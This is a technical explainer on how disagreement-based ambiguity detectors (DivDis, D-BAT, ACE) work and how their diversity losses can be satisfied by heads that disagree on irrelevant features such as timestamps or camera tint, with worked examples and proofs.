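# How disagreement-based detectors of ambiguity fail

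## How disagreement is used to detect ambiguity

Disagreement-based ambiguity detection is a machine-learning technique for finding inputs for which a set of labeled examples doesn't determine the right answer. Engineers train several classifiers on the same labels, push them to give different answers on new, unlabeled inputs, and treat an input as ambiguous if the classifiers disagree on it. The technique comes out of research on image classifiers that score well by relying on the wrong feature. Its two founding methods, DivDis and D-BAT, appeared in February 2022, and ACE followed in September 2025.

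*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a hypothetical training set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that uses the animal and one that uses only the background would both label every picture correctly. A labeled picture of a cow in the desert would show which classifier is right, but the training set has none. The same ambiguity occurs in medicine. Many chest X-rays of patients with a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) also show the thin drain used to treat it, so a classifier can do well by looking for drains. It then does worse on untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

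Ordinary training does not reveal the tie, because it returns only one classifier with a good score, usually one that follows the simpler of the candidate rules. Experiments had suggested this preference for years, and *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proved a version of it for small two-layer networks. In the paper's data, the label depends on whether two coordinates differ, while a third coordinate equals the label almost every time. The network learns the third coordinate first, exponentially fast, and this then hinders it from learning the intended rule about the other two. As the number of dimensions grows, accuracy tends to 100% on inputs where the shortcut is right and to 0% where it is wrong, even when the training set is about as large as the network would need to learn the intended rule if there were no shortcut.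 The proof covers correlations that are close to perfect. For weaker ones, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the intended rule but also keeps the shortcut.

When a misleading feature and the right one fit the training data equally well, more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) studies methods that compare several training environments, meaning batches of data gathered under different conditions. It shows that the right feature can stay unidentifiable even with unlimited data if the misleading feature behaves the same way in every environment. The missing information has to come from another source, and disagreement-based methods take part of it from unlabeled inputs.

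### Terms

A concept is a rule people would recognise, such as "is a cow" or "stands on grass". The intended concept is the one the labelers had in mind. A hypothesis is any function from inputs to labels that a model can represent, whether or not it matches a human concept. The hypothesis class is the set of functions that a given architecture, pretraining and training procedure can reach in practice. The source data are the labeled training set, and the unlabeled set contains other inputs, usually from the setting where the classifier will be used. Most of the methods train several heads, which are small classifiers on top of one shared network. Separately trained networks are called ensemble members.

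Two concepts have a complete spurious correlation when they give the same label on every source example. Lee and colleagues consider the set of all hypotheses in the class whose error on the source distribution is at most some small ε. Under complete correlation, this set contains both the animal rule and the background rule, even at ε = 0. The set is far too large to search, so they compare hypotheses only by their predictions on the unlabeled inputs and treat any two that agree on all of those inputs as the same.

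That makes the choice of unlabeled set important, as Stuart Armstrong, one of the developers of ACE, explained in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. In one example, the labeled images show either a zero above a zero, labeled "zero", or a one above a one, labeled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could also use the upper left curve of either zero or hundreds of other fragments. In unlabeled images with a zero above a one, the top and bottom digits correspond to different labels. Images with swapped left and right halves would distinguish between other features.

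How often the concepts come apart has a name, the mix rate. For two concepts $C_1$ and $C_2$ it is the share of the unlabeled set on which they give different labels:

$$r = P\big(C_1(x) \neq C_2(x)\big)$$

The definition is that of Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, count agreements instead and call the result the spurious ratio, which with two binary concepts is one minus the mix rate. (The "mix ratio" in the DivDis paper is a different quantity. It describes the source data.)

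### The standard test sets

The simplest test is a two-dimensional grid, where inputs are points in a square. The source data fill the upper left quadrant, labeled 0, and the lower right, labeled 1. A left–right rule and an up–down rule both fit these labels perfectly. The unlabeled set covers all four quadrants, and the two rules conflict in the upper right and lower left, so the mix rate is 0.5. The intended concept is the left–right rule, though nothing in the source data favours it.

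Each input in MNIST-CIFAR joins a handwritten digit to a photograph. In the source data, 0s always appear with cars and 1s with trucks, while in the unlabeled set either digit can appear with either vehicle. The intended concept is the vehicle in the photograph, but the digit is much easier to learn.

Waterbirds-CC is the most realistic of the three, although its images are also composites of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds. The original Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images, of which 240 show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. Lee and colleagues removed those 240 so that the background always matches the type of bird. Papers usually report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the classifier handles worst. A classifier that looks only at the background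 gets two groups entirely right and two entirely wrong, so it scores 0%, while coin-flipping scores 50%.

### DivDis: statistically independent heads

DivDis (Diversify and Disambiguate) trains all its heads, normally two, at once. Each training step uses a batch of source data and a batch of unlabeled inputs, and the loss has three parts.

The ordinary classification loss on the source batch makes each head fit the labels. On the unlabeled batch, a second term measures the mutual information between the heads' predictions, that is, how much one head's answer gives away about the other's:

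$$L_{MI}(f_i, f_j) = D_{KL}\big(p(\hat y_i, \hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big)$$

Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It compares how often each pair of answers occurs with how often the pair would occur if the heads were independent, and it is zero only when they are independent. Lee and colleagues chose independence over plain disagreement because a head that always gives the opposite of another head's answer disagrees with it everywhere, yet relies on the same features. Mutual information is as high for such a pair as for two identical heads.

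Independence has a cheap solution, however. A head that gives one label to the entire unlabeled set is independent of everything. The remaining term therefore penalises each head when its overall share of each label strays from an expected share $p(y)$, often copied from the source data:

$$L_{reg}(f_i) = D_{KL}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

The full loss adds the three parts, with weights $\lambda_1$ on mutual information and $\lambda_2$ on the label shares.

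The answer can be checked by hand on the grid. If one head follows the up–down rule and the other the left–right rule, the pairs of answers (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) each cover one quadrant, a quarter of the unlabeled set. Independence predicts the same split for two heads that each answer 1 half of the time. All three parts of the loss can then reach zero. Two identical heads would have mutual information of log 2, about 0.69. Any other pair of straight boundaries that fits the source data also has mutual information above zero, because the two heads disagree on less than half of the square. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, both heads start close to what standard training finds, then move apart towards the two rules after about a hundred steps. Benoit and colleagues later reproduced the result with linear classifiers.

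### D-BAT: each model contradicts the last

D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trains separate networks one after another. The first, $h_1$, gets standard training. The second, $h_2$, must fit the same labels while contradicting $h_1$ on each unlabeled input $x$. Writing $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the probabilities that the two models give to label 1, the loss on such an input is

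$$A(x) = -\log\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\big)$$

The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that the two models answer differently if each draws its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both put 0.9 on label 1, that chance is 0.18 and the loss is about 1.7. If one puts 0.9 and the other 0.1, the chance is 0.82 and the loss falls to about 0.2. A weight α sets how much this term counts relative to fitting the labels. Each further member of the ensemble has to disagree with all the earlier ones.

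D-BAT uses a worst-case argument. Nobody can measure the error of $h_1$ on the unlabeled set, but if the intended concept is among the hypotheses that fit the source data, that error cannot exceed the disagreement between $h_1$ and the hypothesis in that group that disagrees with it most. D-BAT searches for this hypothesis. Pagliardini and colleagues also prove, for a toy problem with two equally predictive features such as color and shape, that when the first model uses only color and the unlabeled inputs contain only mismatched combinations, the second model will use only shape. They train the models in sequence because joint training was unstable and tended to lose the simplest rule, which may be the intended one.

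Suppose $h_1$ has learned the up–down rule on the grid. If the unlabeled set held only the upper right and lower left quadrants, $h_2$ could contradict $h_1$ on all of it and still fit every label, and the only straight boundary that does so is the left–right rule. With all four quadrants this is impossible, because half of the unlabeled points lie where the source data lie, and there $h_2$ must agree with $h_1$ to fit the labels but disagree to minimize the loss. Benoit and colleagues showed that, for straight boundaries and fully confident predictions, $h_2$ becomes the exact reverse of $h_1$ and gets every source label wrong. With less confident classifiers the outcome depends on α, and a large enough α gave the same reversal in their experiments. D-BAT suits a mix rate near 1, while DivDis with balanced labels suits one near 0.5.

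### ACE: disagreement on a chosen share

ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) trains its heads to disagree on only part of the unlabeled set. The user supplies a lower bound $\bar r$ on the mix rate. With two heads, a training step runs as follows.

1. Both heads train on the source labels in the usual way.
2. For every unlabeled input in the batch, the program computes the probability that head 1 answers 0 and head 2 answers 1, and the probability of the reverse.
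3. For each of these two patterns it selects the $k$ inputs with the highest probability, where $k$ is half of $\bar r$ times the batch size.
4. It treats the pattern as if it were the true pair of labels for those inputs (a "pseudo-label") and trains both heads towards it. The other unlabeled inputs add nothing to the loss.

In symbols, with $\ell$ for the ordinary classification loss and $T_{01}$ and $T_{10}$ for the two selections:

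$$L_T = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{01}} \big[\ell(0 \mid x, f_1) + \ell(1 \mid x, f_2)\big] + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{10}} \big[\ell(1 \mid x, f_1) + \ell(0 \mid x, f_2)\big]$$

The selection changes with every batch, and the bound rises from zero to its final value during training. Small accidental differences between the heads therefore grow into large ones at the points where the heads already differ most. When label patterns are imbalanced, as on Waterbirds-CC, Daniels and colleagues pool the two selections and take the most probable cases overall.

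They also replaced the grid's uniform quadrants with a tight cluster of points in the middle of each. A batch of 128 unlabeled points, for example, would have about 32 per cluster. At the start, both boundaries run near the diagonal, through or close to the two conflicting clusters, and differ a little by chance. With a bound of 0.5, the final selection is 32 points per pattern, so the loss eventually covers both conflicting clusters in full, and one head learns the up–down rule while the other learns the left–right rule. With a bound of 0.1, the loss covers only six points per pattern. Each head should still classify the rest of the cluster the same way as those six, since a boundary well clear of them has little room to cut through their neighbours. Without gaps between the clusters, this would no longer hold. A bound above the true mix rate forces some of the pseudo-labels to be wrong.

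### Choosing a head and flagging an input

Researchers can use the trained heads in two ways: they can select the head that follows the intended concept and discard the others, or they can keep all the heads and flag any input on which they disagree. Only the second use is ambiguity detection, but most published experiments measure the first.

To choose a head, Lee and colleagues rank the unlabeled inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ, ask a person to label the top few, and keep the head that gets the most right. They normally used 16 labels, though one was enough on MNIST-CIFAR. On Waterbirds-CC, the chosen head reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, against 7.0% for standard training. An ordinary ensemble of two with the same selection step reached 36.0%, so training the heads to differ accounts for about 46 of the 75 points gained. On a version of MultiNLI, which tests whether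 one sentence follows from another, worst-group accuracy rose from 22.8% to 71.5%. The gain on the chest X-rays was much smaller. For patients without a drain, the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.717 to 0.737.

D-BAT has had comparable success. Pagliardini and colleagues tested it on digits whose color reveals the label in training but not in testing, and report 90.2% accuracy, compared with 12.3% for standard training. On tumor images from a hospital absent from the training data, they report 93.1%, compared with 80.3%. In 2025, Daniels and colleagues ran all three methods on six data sets with complete correlation and found that each method did well when the mix rate matched its assumptions.

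A well-chosen head implies less about the alarm than one might hope. Arithmetic on the grid shows how far the two measures can differ. The intended concept is again the left–right rule, and each of the four quadrants holds the same number of unlabeled points.

| Pair of heads | Accuracy of the better head | Conflicting inputs flagged | Clear inputs flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left–right and up–down | 100% | 100% | 0% |
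| Up–down and diagonal | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Left–right and a head that guesses on unlabeled inputs | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Up–down and its reverse | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Checking accuracy on the source data would expose the reversed head in the last row, but not the guessing head, which by assumption fits the source data. An experimenter who reports only the better head's accuracy would record a perfect score.

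Low accuracy on the intended concept is better evidence about detection than high accuracy is. When two concepts conflict on an input and there are only two labels, two heads that both miss the intended concept must give the same wrong answer, so the detector doesn't flag the input. If each head were right on just 7% of some group of conflicting inputs, the two could disagree on at most 14% of that group. Low accuracy for every head therefore means the detector misses ambiguity, but high accuracy for one head doesn't show how well the detector works unless the other head is measured too.

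Daniels and colleagues measured accuracy on both the bird and the background, which makes their results more useful here. On the original Waterbirds data, with its 240 exceptions, DivDis heads reached 91.0% accuracy on the bird and 72.9% on the background, while ACE with a bound of 0.5 reached 92.8% and 90.7%. The two methods are nearly equal at classifying birds but differ widely at flagging. The decision to flag an image is wrong exactly when one head errs and the other does not, so these figures put the flagging error rate between 18% and 36% for DivDis and between 2% and 17% for ACE.

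The amount of disagreement is poor evidence of ambiguity by itself, because the training losses largely determine it. Independent heads with balanced answers disagree on half of the unlabeled set whatever it contains. D-BAT pushes towards disagreement on every input, and ACE pushes towards disagreement on a share of inputs set by the user. Only which inputs produce disagreement can provide information about the data.

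Most direct tests of flagging use unfamiliar inputs rather than ambiguous ones. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles on five classes of photographs, then showed them images from a different collection. Ordinary ensembles often gave more than 90% probability to some class, while D-BAT ensembles correctly stayed below 70% in most cases. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) applies the same idea to remote-sensing images, with heads that must agree on clean images and differ on blurred ones. Blurred images are unfamiliar but not ambiguous in the sense used here. An image can also be ambiguous when everything in it is familiar, such as a cow in the desert. The closest to a proper test is an experiment by Daniels and colleagues on measurement tampering, where the detector has to separate real good outcomes from faked ones.

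An ambiguity detector must flag every input on which the concepts conflict, and no others. In the cows and camels example, it must flag a cow on sand or a camel on grass, but not a cow on a kind of grass that is absent from the training set.

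## Classifiers that disagree without using different features

The disagreement terms in DivDis, D-BAT and ACE depend only on the heads' answers, not on which part of an image led to them. Heads can therefore meet the disagreement target by differing in ways that have nothing to do with the concepts in question.

The simplest case is a classifier and its exact opposite, the pair that led Lee and colleagues to prefer independence to plain disagreement. If one head answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, and the other answers the reverse on the unlabeled set, a detector built on them would flag every unlabeled photograph, though both heads use only the background. D-BAT's disagreement loss is zero for this pair, so only the source labels can prevent it. A head that can distinguish unlabeled images from source images could still fit those labels and reverse its answers only on the unlabeled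 images. The mutual information term in DivDis does rule out the pair, because each head's answer determines the other's.

### A meaningless pair with zero mutual information

Requiring two heads to give independent answers rules out a head that reverses all of the other's answers, but still allows one that reverses a random half of them. Suppose the camera used after deployment prints a timestamp on a random half of its photographs, and no source photograph has one. Head 1 answers by background. Head 2 also answers by background, but reverses its answer when the photograph has a timestamp. Both heads fit every source label.

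Take 400 unlabeled photographs, 200 on grass and 200 on sand, with timestamps on 100 of each. The four combinations of answers then occur exactly 100 times each, so the mutual information is zero. Each head also gives each label 200 times, so the label-share term is zero if the expected share is one half. The same holds for any head $f$ and any irrelevant bit $b$ that is 1 on half of the unlabeled set and independent of $f$. If $g(x) = f(x) \oplus b(x)$, where $\oplus$ means "flip the answer when the bit is 1", then

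$$P(f=a,\ g=c) = P(f=a)\,P(b = a \oplus c) = \tfrac12\,P(f=a) = P(f=a)\,P(g=c)$$

The detector now flags the 200 photographs with timestamps. If animals, backgrounds and timestamps are all evenly mixed, it flags half of the conflicting inputs and half of the clear ones, which is no better than chance. Each head classifies the animal correctly 50% of the time, yet the DivDis loss is as low as it would be if one head followed the animal and the other followed the background.

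### Many different hypotheses, none better than chance

In 2023 Benoit and colleagues proved that adding more heads does not solve this problem by itself. If a model can represent any labeling of $n$ unlabeled inputs, all $2^n$ labelings are consistent with the source labels. Their Proposition 2 states that some set of $2n-1$ labelings exists in which every pair agrees on at most half of the inputs and none agrees with the true labels on more than half. A training method could find all $2n-1$ and meet its diversity target for every pair, yet have no head that is more accurate than random guessing.

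The proof uses a Hadamard matrix, a square array of plus and minus signs in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. This one has four rows:

$$H_4=\begin{pmatrix}+&+&+&+\\+&-&+&-\\+&+&-&-\\+&-&-&+\end{pmatrix}$$

If plus means 0 and minus means 1, the rows of the matrix give four labelings, and reversing every sign gives four more. Suppose the four unlabeled inputs are, in order, a cow on grass, a cow on sand, a camel on grass and a camel on sand, with 0 for "cow" and 1 for "camel". The true labeling is then 0011, the third row.

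| Labeling | Rule that produces it | Correct answers out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0011 | The animal (true labels) | 4 |
| 0000 | Always "cow" | 2 |
| 0101 | The background | 2 |
| 0110 | "Camel" for unusual pairings | 2 |
| 1111 | Always "camel" | 2 |
| 1010 | The background, reversed | 2 |
| 1001 | "Camel" for usual pairings | 2 |
| 1100 | The animal, reversed | 0 |

Removing the true labeling leaves seven, which is $2 \times 4 - 1$. Of the 21 pairs among them, 18 agree on two photographs and the other three are exact opposites. Six of the seven labelings are right on half of the photographs and the seventh is wrong on all of them, as the proposition requires.

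Some of these pairs also meet DivDis's stricter condition. The labelings 0101 and 0110 produce each combination of answers once, and each uses both labels equally often, so both unlabeled terms of the loss are zero. They differ only on the last two photographs, so a detector built on them would flag both camels and neither cow. It would flag the camel on sand, which is clear, and miss the cow on sand.

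If the true labeling is not among the eight, as with 0001, the proof flips the same positions in all eight so that one of them matches it. This doesn't change how often any two of them agree.

Benoit and colleagues state the binary result for any $n$, but their proof needs a Hadamard matrix with $n$ rows. Such matrices exist only when $n$ is 1, 2 or a multiple of 4, and a standard construction covers every power of two. With three unlabeled inputs, at most three hypotheses can meet the requirements, although the formula gives five. Their version for more than two classes does state that the number of classes must be a prime $q$ and that $n$ must be a power of $q$. The restriction hardly matters for the large unlabeled sets used in practice, because dropping a few inputs brings $n$ to a suitable size. With 4,096 inputs, there can be 8,191 such hypotheses.

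### Diversity from errors that cancel

The proposition shows that useless diversity is possible, but not that training produces it. Ordinary ensembles, which average their members' predictions, provide some evidence that training can. Engineers usually train the members separately, but they could instead train them jointly to minimise the loss of the averaged prediction. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.10% accuracy when trained independently and 62.74% when trained jointly. With the other seven network designs tested, joint training was also less accurate, by 4 to 14 percentage points.

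Their explanation starts from a definition. The diversity of an ensemble is the average loss of its members minus the loss of the ensemble:

$$\text{DIV} = \overline{\text{ERR}} - \text{ERR}$$

For squared error, DIV is the average squared distance between each member's prediction and the ensemble's prediction. Joint training minimises ERR, which equals $\overline{\text{ERR}} - \text{DIV}$, so it rewards diversity whether or not the engineer intended that.

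Suppose the correct value is 10 and two members both predict 9. The ensemble predicts 9, its loss is 1, and diversity is zero. If one prediction rises by 5 and the other falls by 5, the members predict 14 and 4, but their average is still 9 and the ensemble's loss is still 1. The average individual loss has risen from 1 to 26 and diversity from 0 to 25, though neither member has learned anything new about the input. Gradient descent on a shared loss is enough to produce this effect, which Jeffares and colleagues call learner collusion.

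They looked for three signs of it on four regression data sets, using a weight $\beta$ to move gradually from independent training ($\beta = 0$) to joint training ($\beta = 1$). Diversity stayed low for most values of $\beta$, then rose steeply near 1, often to well above the ensemble's own error. They next removed each member's constant offset relative to the ensemble, which leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged. With joint training, these offsets, which do not depend on the input, typically made up about half of the diversity. Finally, they dropped some members at random before testing. This badly damaged jointly trained ensembles, because the remaining members' errors no longer cancelled, but had little effect on the others. They also proved that the objective has no minimum when $\beta$ is above 1, because the reward for diversity can then grow faster than the members' individual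 losses.

Two papers from late 2026 dispute parts of this account. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026), on decoding speech from non-invasive brain recordings, points out that if the ensemble's loss stays the same, every unit of added diversity raises the average individual loss by one unit. The example above confirms this, but joint training does not penalise individual loss, so the increase does not affect what it minimises. The paper's stronger objection is that, in its speech task, the diversity learned in joint training carried over to new data, so collusion is not inevitable. *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures* (2026) attributes the weak results of joint training to optimisation. Minimising the ensemble's loss directly left that loss higher on the training data than minimising a mixture of the individual and joint losses did.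 If that holds generally, poor generalisation cannot be the whole explanation. Both objections concern why joint ensembles score badly, and neither accounts for the constant offsets.

Joint training uses no unlabeled set and requires only the averaged prediction to fit the labels. DivDis and D-BAT instead require every head to fit the source labels separately and do not average the heads during training, so cancelling offsets on the source data would raise their loss. The ImageNet figures are therefore not evidence about either method. The weakness of the measure does carry over, because a number that rises as predictions move apart will also rise when they move apart for no good reason. A member that drifts away from a correct answer on labeled data at least increases its own loss, but an unlabeled input has no individual loss to increase, so the penalty identified in the speech paper disappears.

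### Where the added disagreement falls

The effect of extra disagreement on a detector depends on which inputs the classifiers disagree about. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) tested 574 ensembles on four image collections, with four ways of adjusting diversity during training. Encouraging diversity improved 73% of the 86 ensembles of small networks. Of the 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and did not significantly change another 29%. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18s scored 71.49% with standard training, 71.10% with moderate encouragement and 70.16% with strong encouragement. Discouraging diversity was mostly harmless for large networks.

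To find out why, Abe and colleagues took the test images on which encouraging diversity had increased it most and checked how a standard ensemble classified them. It classified most of them correctly, so the extra disagreement had not concentrated on the doubtful images. They argue that this is to be expected, since a training method that spread predictions apart only where they were wrong would amount to a perfect error detector. When every member is already confident and correct, diversity can only increase if at least one member becomes less confident or less accurate. Large networks are confident and correct on most images, and small ones less often, which explains why the two had opposite results.

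This finding bears more closely on ambiguity detection than learner collusion does, because it concerns which inputs the members disagree about. It is still limited evidence, because the labels in these data sets settle the question and so left little ambiguity to detect. The members were also pushed to differ on the training images rather than on a separate unlabeled set. In the literature they reviewed, Abe and colleagues found significant gains from encouraging diversity only with small networks or additional training data, and an unlabeled set is additional data. But unlabeled sets usually contain many clear inputs, so a method that encourages disagreement on the whole set, as D-BAT does, runs the same risk.

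### Simplicity as a safeguard

Defenders of these methods can reply that real networks do not choose freely among all possible labelings, and the table of eight labelings supports them. Two of its four photographs, the cow on grass and the camel on sand, are just like the source data, so any head that has learned something from the source labels should output 0 for one and 1 for the other. Only two of the eight labelings do this, the one by animal and the one by background, so ordinary generalisation rules out all the meaningless ones.

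The timestamp pair passes that test, but it requires a complicated head that recognises both the background and the timestamp and combines the two. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved that, in a similar situation, a small network learns a single informative coordinate long before it learns a rule that combines two others. A head that relies on the animal would reach the same DivDis loss without combining features, so training should find that head first if the animal is easy enough to recognise.

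Lee and colleagues have direct evidence that heads can learn to rely on different features. In a three-dimensional version of the grid, they measured how strongly each classifier's answers correlated with each input coordinate. The DivDis heads depended on different coordinates, while independently trained models used a roughly equal mixture of all three. For MNIST-CIFAR, they applied Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the image regions that most affect a prediction, to a randomly chosen source image. One head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, although both gave the same label. This is only one image, but the selected heads' accuracy on MNIST-CIFAR and Waterbirds-CC suggests that the heads did use different features on those data sets.

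However, a rule can be simple for a network without being a concept. On the grid, the straight boundary that stays farthest from the source data is the diagonal, which corresponds to neither the left–right nor the up–down rule. Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads, which spread over the whole range of boundaries that fit the source labels, including the diagonal. They present this as good coverage, which it is, but it also means that most of the heads followed blends of the two concepts.

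Benoit and colleagues tested the role of simplicity on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The intended rule divided the classes into two groups of five. The competing rule was a labeling from 2022 work by Andrei Atanov and colleagues, who had searched by computer for labelings that networks learn easily and found many that match no human category. The two rules gave the same label to every source image but were unrelated on the unlabeled images.

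The experimenters trained heads with D-BAT and DivDis, then measured how natural each head's answers were for a network. They relabeled the data with those answers, trained two new networks on it from different starting points, and recorded how often the two agreed on images that neither had seen. This "agreement score" was 0.83 for the intended concept and 0.63 for a control with random labels outside the source data. The D-BAT and DivDis heads scored 0.82 and 0.81, so they had not labeled the images at random. Yet they matched the intended concept on only 60.1% and 57.3% of test images, where guessing gives 50%. Two other network designs gave similar results.

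On Waterbirds, the heads had even higher agreement scores (0.89 for D-BAT and 0.91 for DivDis) than the intended concept (0.84), but their worst-group accuracies were 25.3% and 28.9%. Those networks were not pretrained, and pretraining makes a large difference to accuracy on this data set. These experiments don't identify the rules the heads learned, but they show that a bias towards simple functions excludes noise far more reliably than it excludes rules that are easy for networks to learn and meaningless to people.

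### Boundaries in sparse regions

As a further safeguard, ACE trains its heads towards firm pseudo-labels, which penalises uncertain predictions on the selected inputs. Because predictions are uncertain near a boundary, this favours boundaries that run through sparse regions rather than dense clusters. Density here means density in the network's internal representation, not among raw pixels. Daniels and colleagues argue that this preference steers the heads towards human concepts, on the assumption that the boundaries of human concepts also lie in sparse regions. They appeal to the natural abstractions hypothesis, roughly the idea that the world is structured so that different learners arrive at the same categories.

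If the assumption holds, ACE should avoid blends such as the diagonal, and some results fit this. On the original Waterbirds data, ACE with a bound of 0.5 classified the background far more accurately than DivDis, which has no comparable push toward sparse regions. But the two methods also differ in how much disagreement they demand and on which inputs, so the comparison cannot show that this push caused the improvement. Daniels and colleagues leave to future work softer versions of the loss, which might separate these effects.

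The original form of the grid violates the assumption, because the unlabeled points fill the square evenly and neither the left–right nor the up–down boundary runs through a gap. Daniels and colleagues instead used clusters with a standard deviation of 0.01. On a square two units wide, the centre of each cluster would be 50 standard deviations from the nearest boundary, a degree of separation that few real features have.

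On the even grid, a loose bound would give a poor detector. With a bound of 0.1, two straight boundaries on either side of the diagonal could bring the loss close to zero while disagreeing on little more than 10% of the square. The concepts conflict on half of the square, so the detector would miss almost four fifths of the conflicting inputs.

Many human concepts resemble the even grid. In many countries the line between child and adult is the eighteenth birthday, and many people are 17 or 18. Doctors define a fever by a threshold on a continuous scale. Cows and camels fit the assumption better because almost nothing lies between them. A network's representation may contain a gap that the raw measurements lack, but there is little reason to expect the gap to fall exactly where people happened to draw the line.

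Gaps in the data can also appear where there is no relevant concept. Photographs with and without a timestamp may form separate clusters, so a rule that depends on the timestamp would also have its boundary in a sparse region. Suppose one ACE head classifies by animal, and the second does the same except that it outputs "camel" whenever there is a timestamp. With the even mixture used earlier, they disagree on the cows with timestamps, which are a quarter of the unlabeled set. In the version of ACE that pools the two patterns of disagreement, a bound of 0.25 or less allows the loss to reach zero. The second head doesn't need the complicated rule that DivDis would require, because a linear head can give the timestamp enough weight to outweigh the animal. The detector would then flag only cows with timestamps, whatever they were standing on.

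Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads may fit the source labels but disagree based on unrelated features. To address this, they suggest penalising the distance between the network's representations of source and unlabeled inputs. That could suppress the timestamp, which occurs only in the unlabeled set. But the pairing of a cow with sand also occurs only there, so too strong a penalty could also suppress the difference the detector needs.

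## Unlabeled images that are easy to tell from the training set

The timestamp in the earlier examples appears on only some of the unlabeled photographs, but often all the unlabeled images can be told apart from the source data. They may come from another hospital's scanner or show different kinds of objects, and a batch may include stray or corrupted files. These differences are unrelated to the label, yet they give a head an easy way to disagree.

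### A head that learns where an image came from

Suppose one camera took all the labeled photographs of cows and camels, and another, which adds a slight green tint, took all the unlabeled ones. Head 1 answers by background. Head 2 copies head 1 when there is no tint and reverses it when there is. With $d(x) = 1$ for tinted photographs and 0 for the rest,

$$h_2(x) = h_1(x) \oplus d(x)$$

Head 2 fits every source label because $d$ is 0 throughout the source data. On the unlabeled set $d$ is always 1, so the heads always disagree, and D-BAT's disagreement loss is close to zero if both are confident. Yet head 2 has learned only to recognise the tint. A detector built on this pair would flag an unambiguous image, such as a tinted cow on grass, and miss an ambiguous one, such as an untinted cow on sand. It would detect new photographs rather than ones whose labels are in doubt. Testing on held-out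 source images wouldn't expose this, since both heads classify those correctly.

DivDis penalises a complete reversal but, as with the timestamp, would not penalise a partial one. If bright and dark photographs are equally common on grass and on sand, head 2 could use the background for untinted photographs and brightness for tinted ones. The detector would then flag half of the tinted photographs, regardless of the animal.

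A few stray inputs can be enough to make ACE fail. Suppose there are 1,000 unlabeled photographs with animals and backgrounds evenly mixed, and 100 of them are tinted. With a bound of 0.1, and treating the whole set as one batch, ACE selects 50 photographs for each pattern of disagreement. A head that reverses the background rule on the tinted photographs produces exactly 50 of each, so the loss can reach zero while the detector misses 450 of the 500 conflicting inputs. With a bound of 0.5, ACE needs 250 of each pattern, which a head can produce by classifying the animal but not by reversing the background rule on only the tinted photographs. A low bound is the cautious choice when the mix rate is unknown, but it makes ACE more vulnerable to contamination.

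Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the two data sets apart is "easier than learning to utilize diverse features". Daniels and colleagues' warning about unrelated features, that disagreement alone is "not always sufficient", also applies here.

D-BAT's tuning results also show signs of this problem. The best weight α on its disagreement term ranged from 1 down to 0.000001, and larger networks needed smaller values. Pagliardini and colleagues attribute this partly to large networks being better at finding shortcuts for disagreeing. Daniels and colleagues got extremely poor results on the original Waterbirds when they chose D-BAT models by total loss on held-out data. They think this is probably because D-BAT can overfit the disagreement term. Neither group checked what the second model had learned in these cases, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

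### What the unlabeled images must contain

Theorem 3.1 in the D-BAT paper is the result mentioned earlier, that the second model will use shape if the first uses color. Write $C$ for the color, $S$ for the shape and $Y$ for the label, each 0 or 1. With the two mismatched inputs in equal numbers as the unlabeled set, the second model's disagreement loss is

$$\tfrac12\big[-\log P_2(Y{=}0 \mid C{=}1, S{=}0) \;-\; \log P_2(Y{=}1 \mid C{=}0, S{=}1)\big]$$

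This is smallest when both probabilities are 1, which means the second model answers with the shape on both mismatched inputs. The source labels already require it to answer with the shape on the two matched inputs, so it follows shape on every input.

The proof depends on the unlabeled set containing the features in new combinations, which Pagliardini and colleagues call counterfactual correlations. It also depends on the inputs having no other features. Adding a marker that is 0 on source data and 1 on unlabeled data brings back the copy-and-reverse solution:

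| Input | Color, shape, marker | Model 1 (color) | Shape model | Copy-and-reverse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Source | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unlabeled | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlabeled | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Later, clear | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Later, conflicting | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last two columns are identical for all the training data, so even someone who knew the true labels of the unlabeled inputs could not tell which second model D-BAT had found. The difference appears only later, when the copy-and-reverse model causes a false alarm on the clear input and misses the conflicting one.

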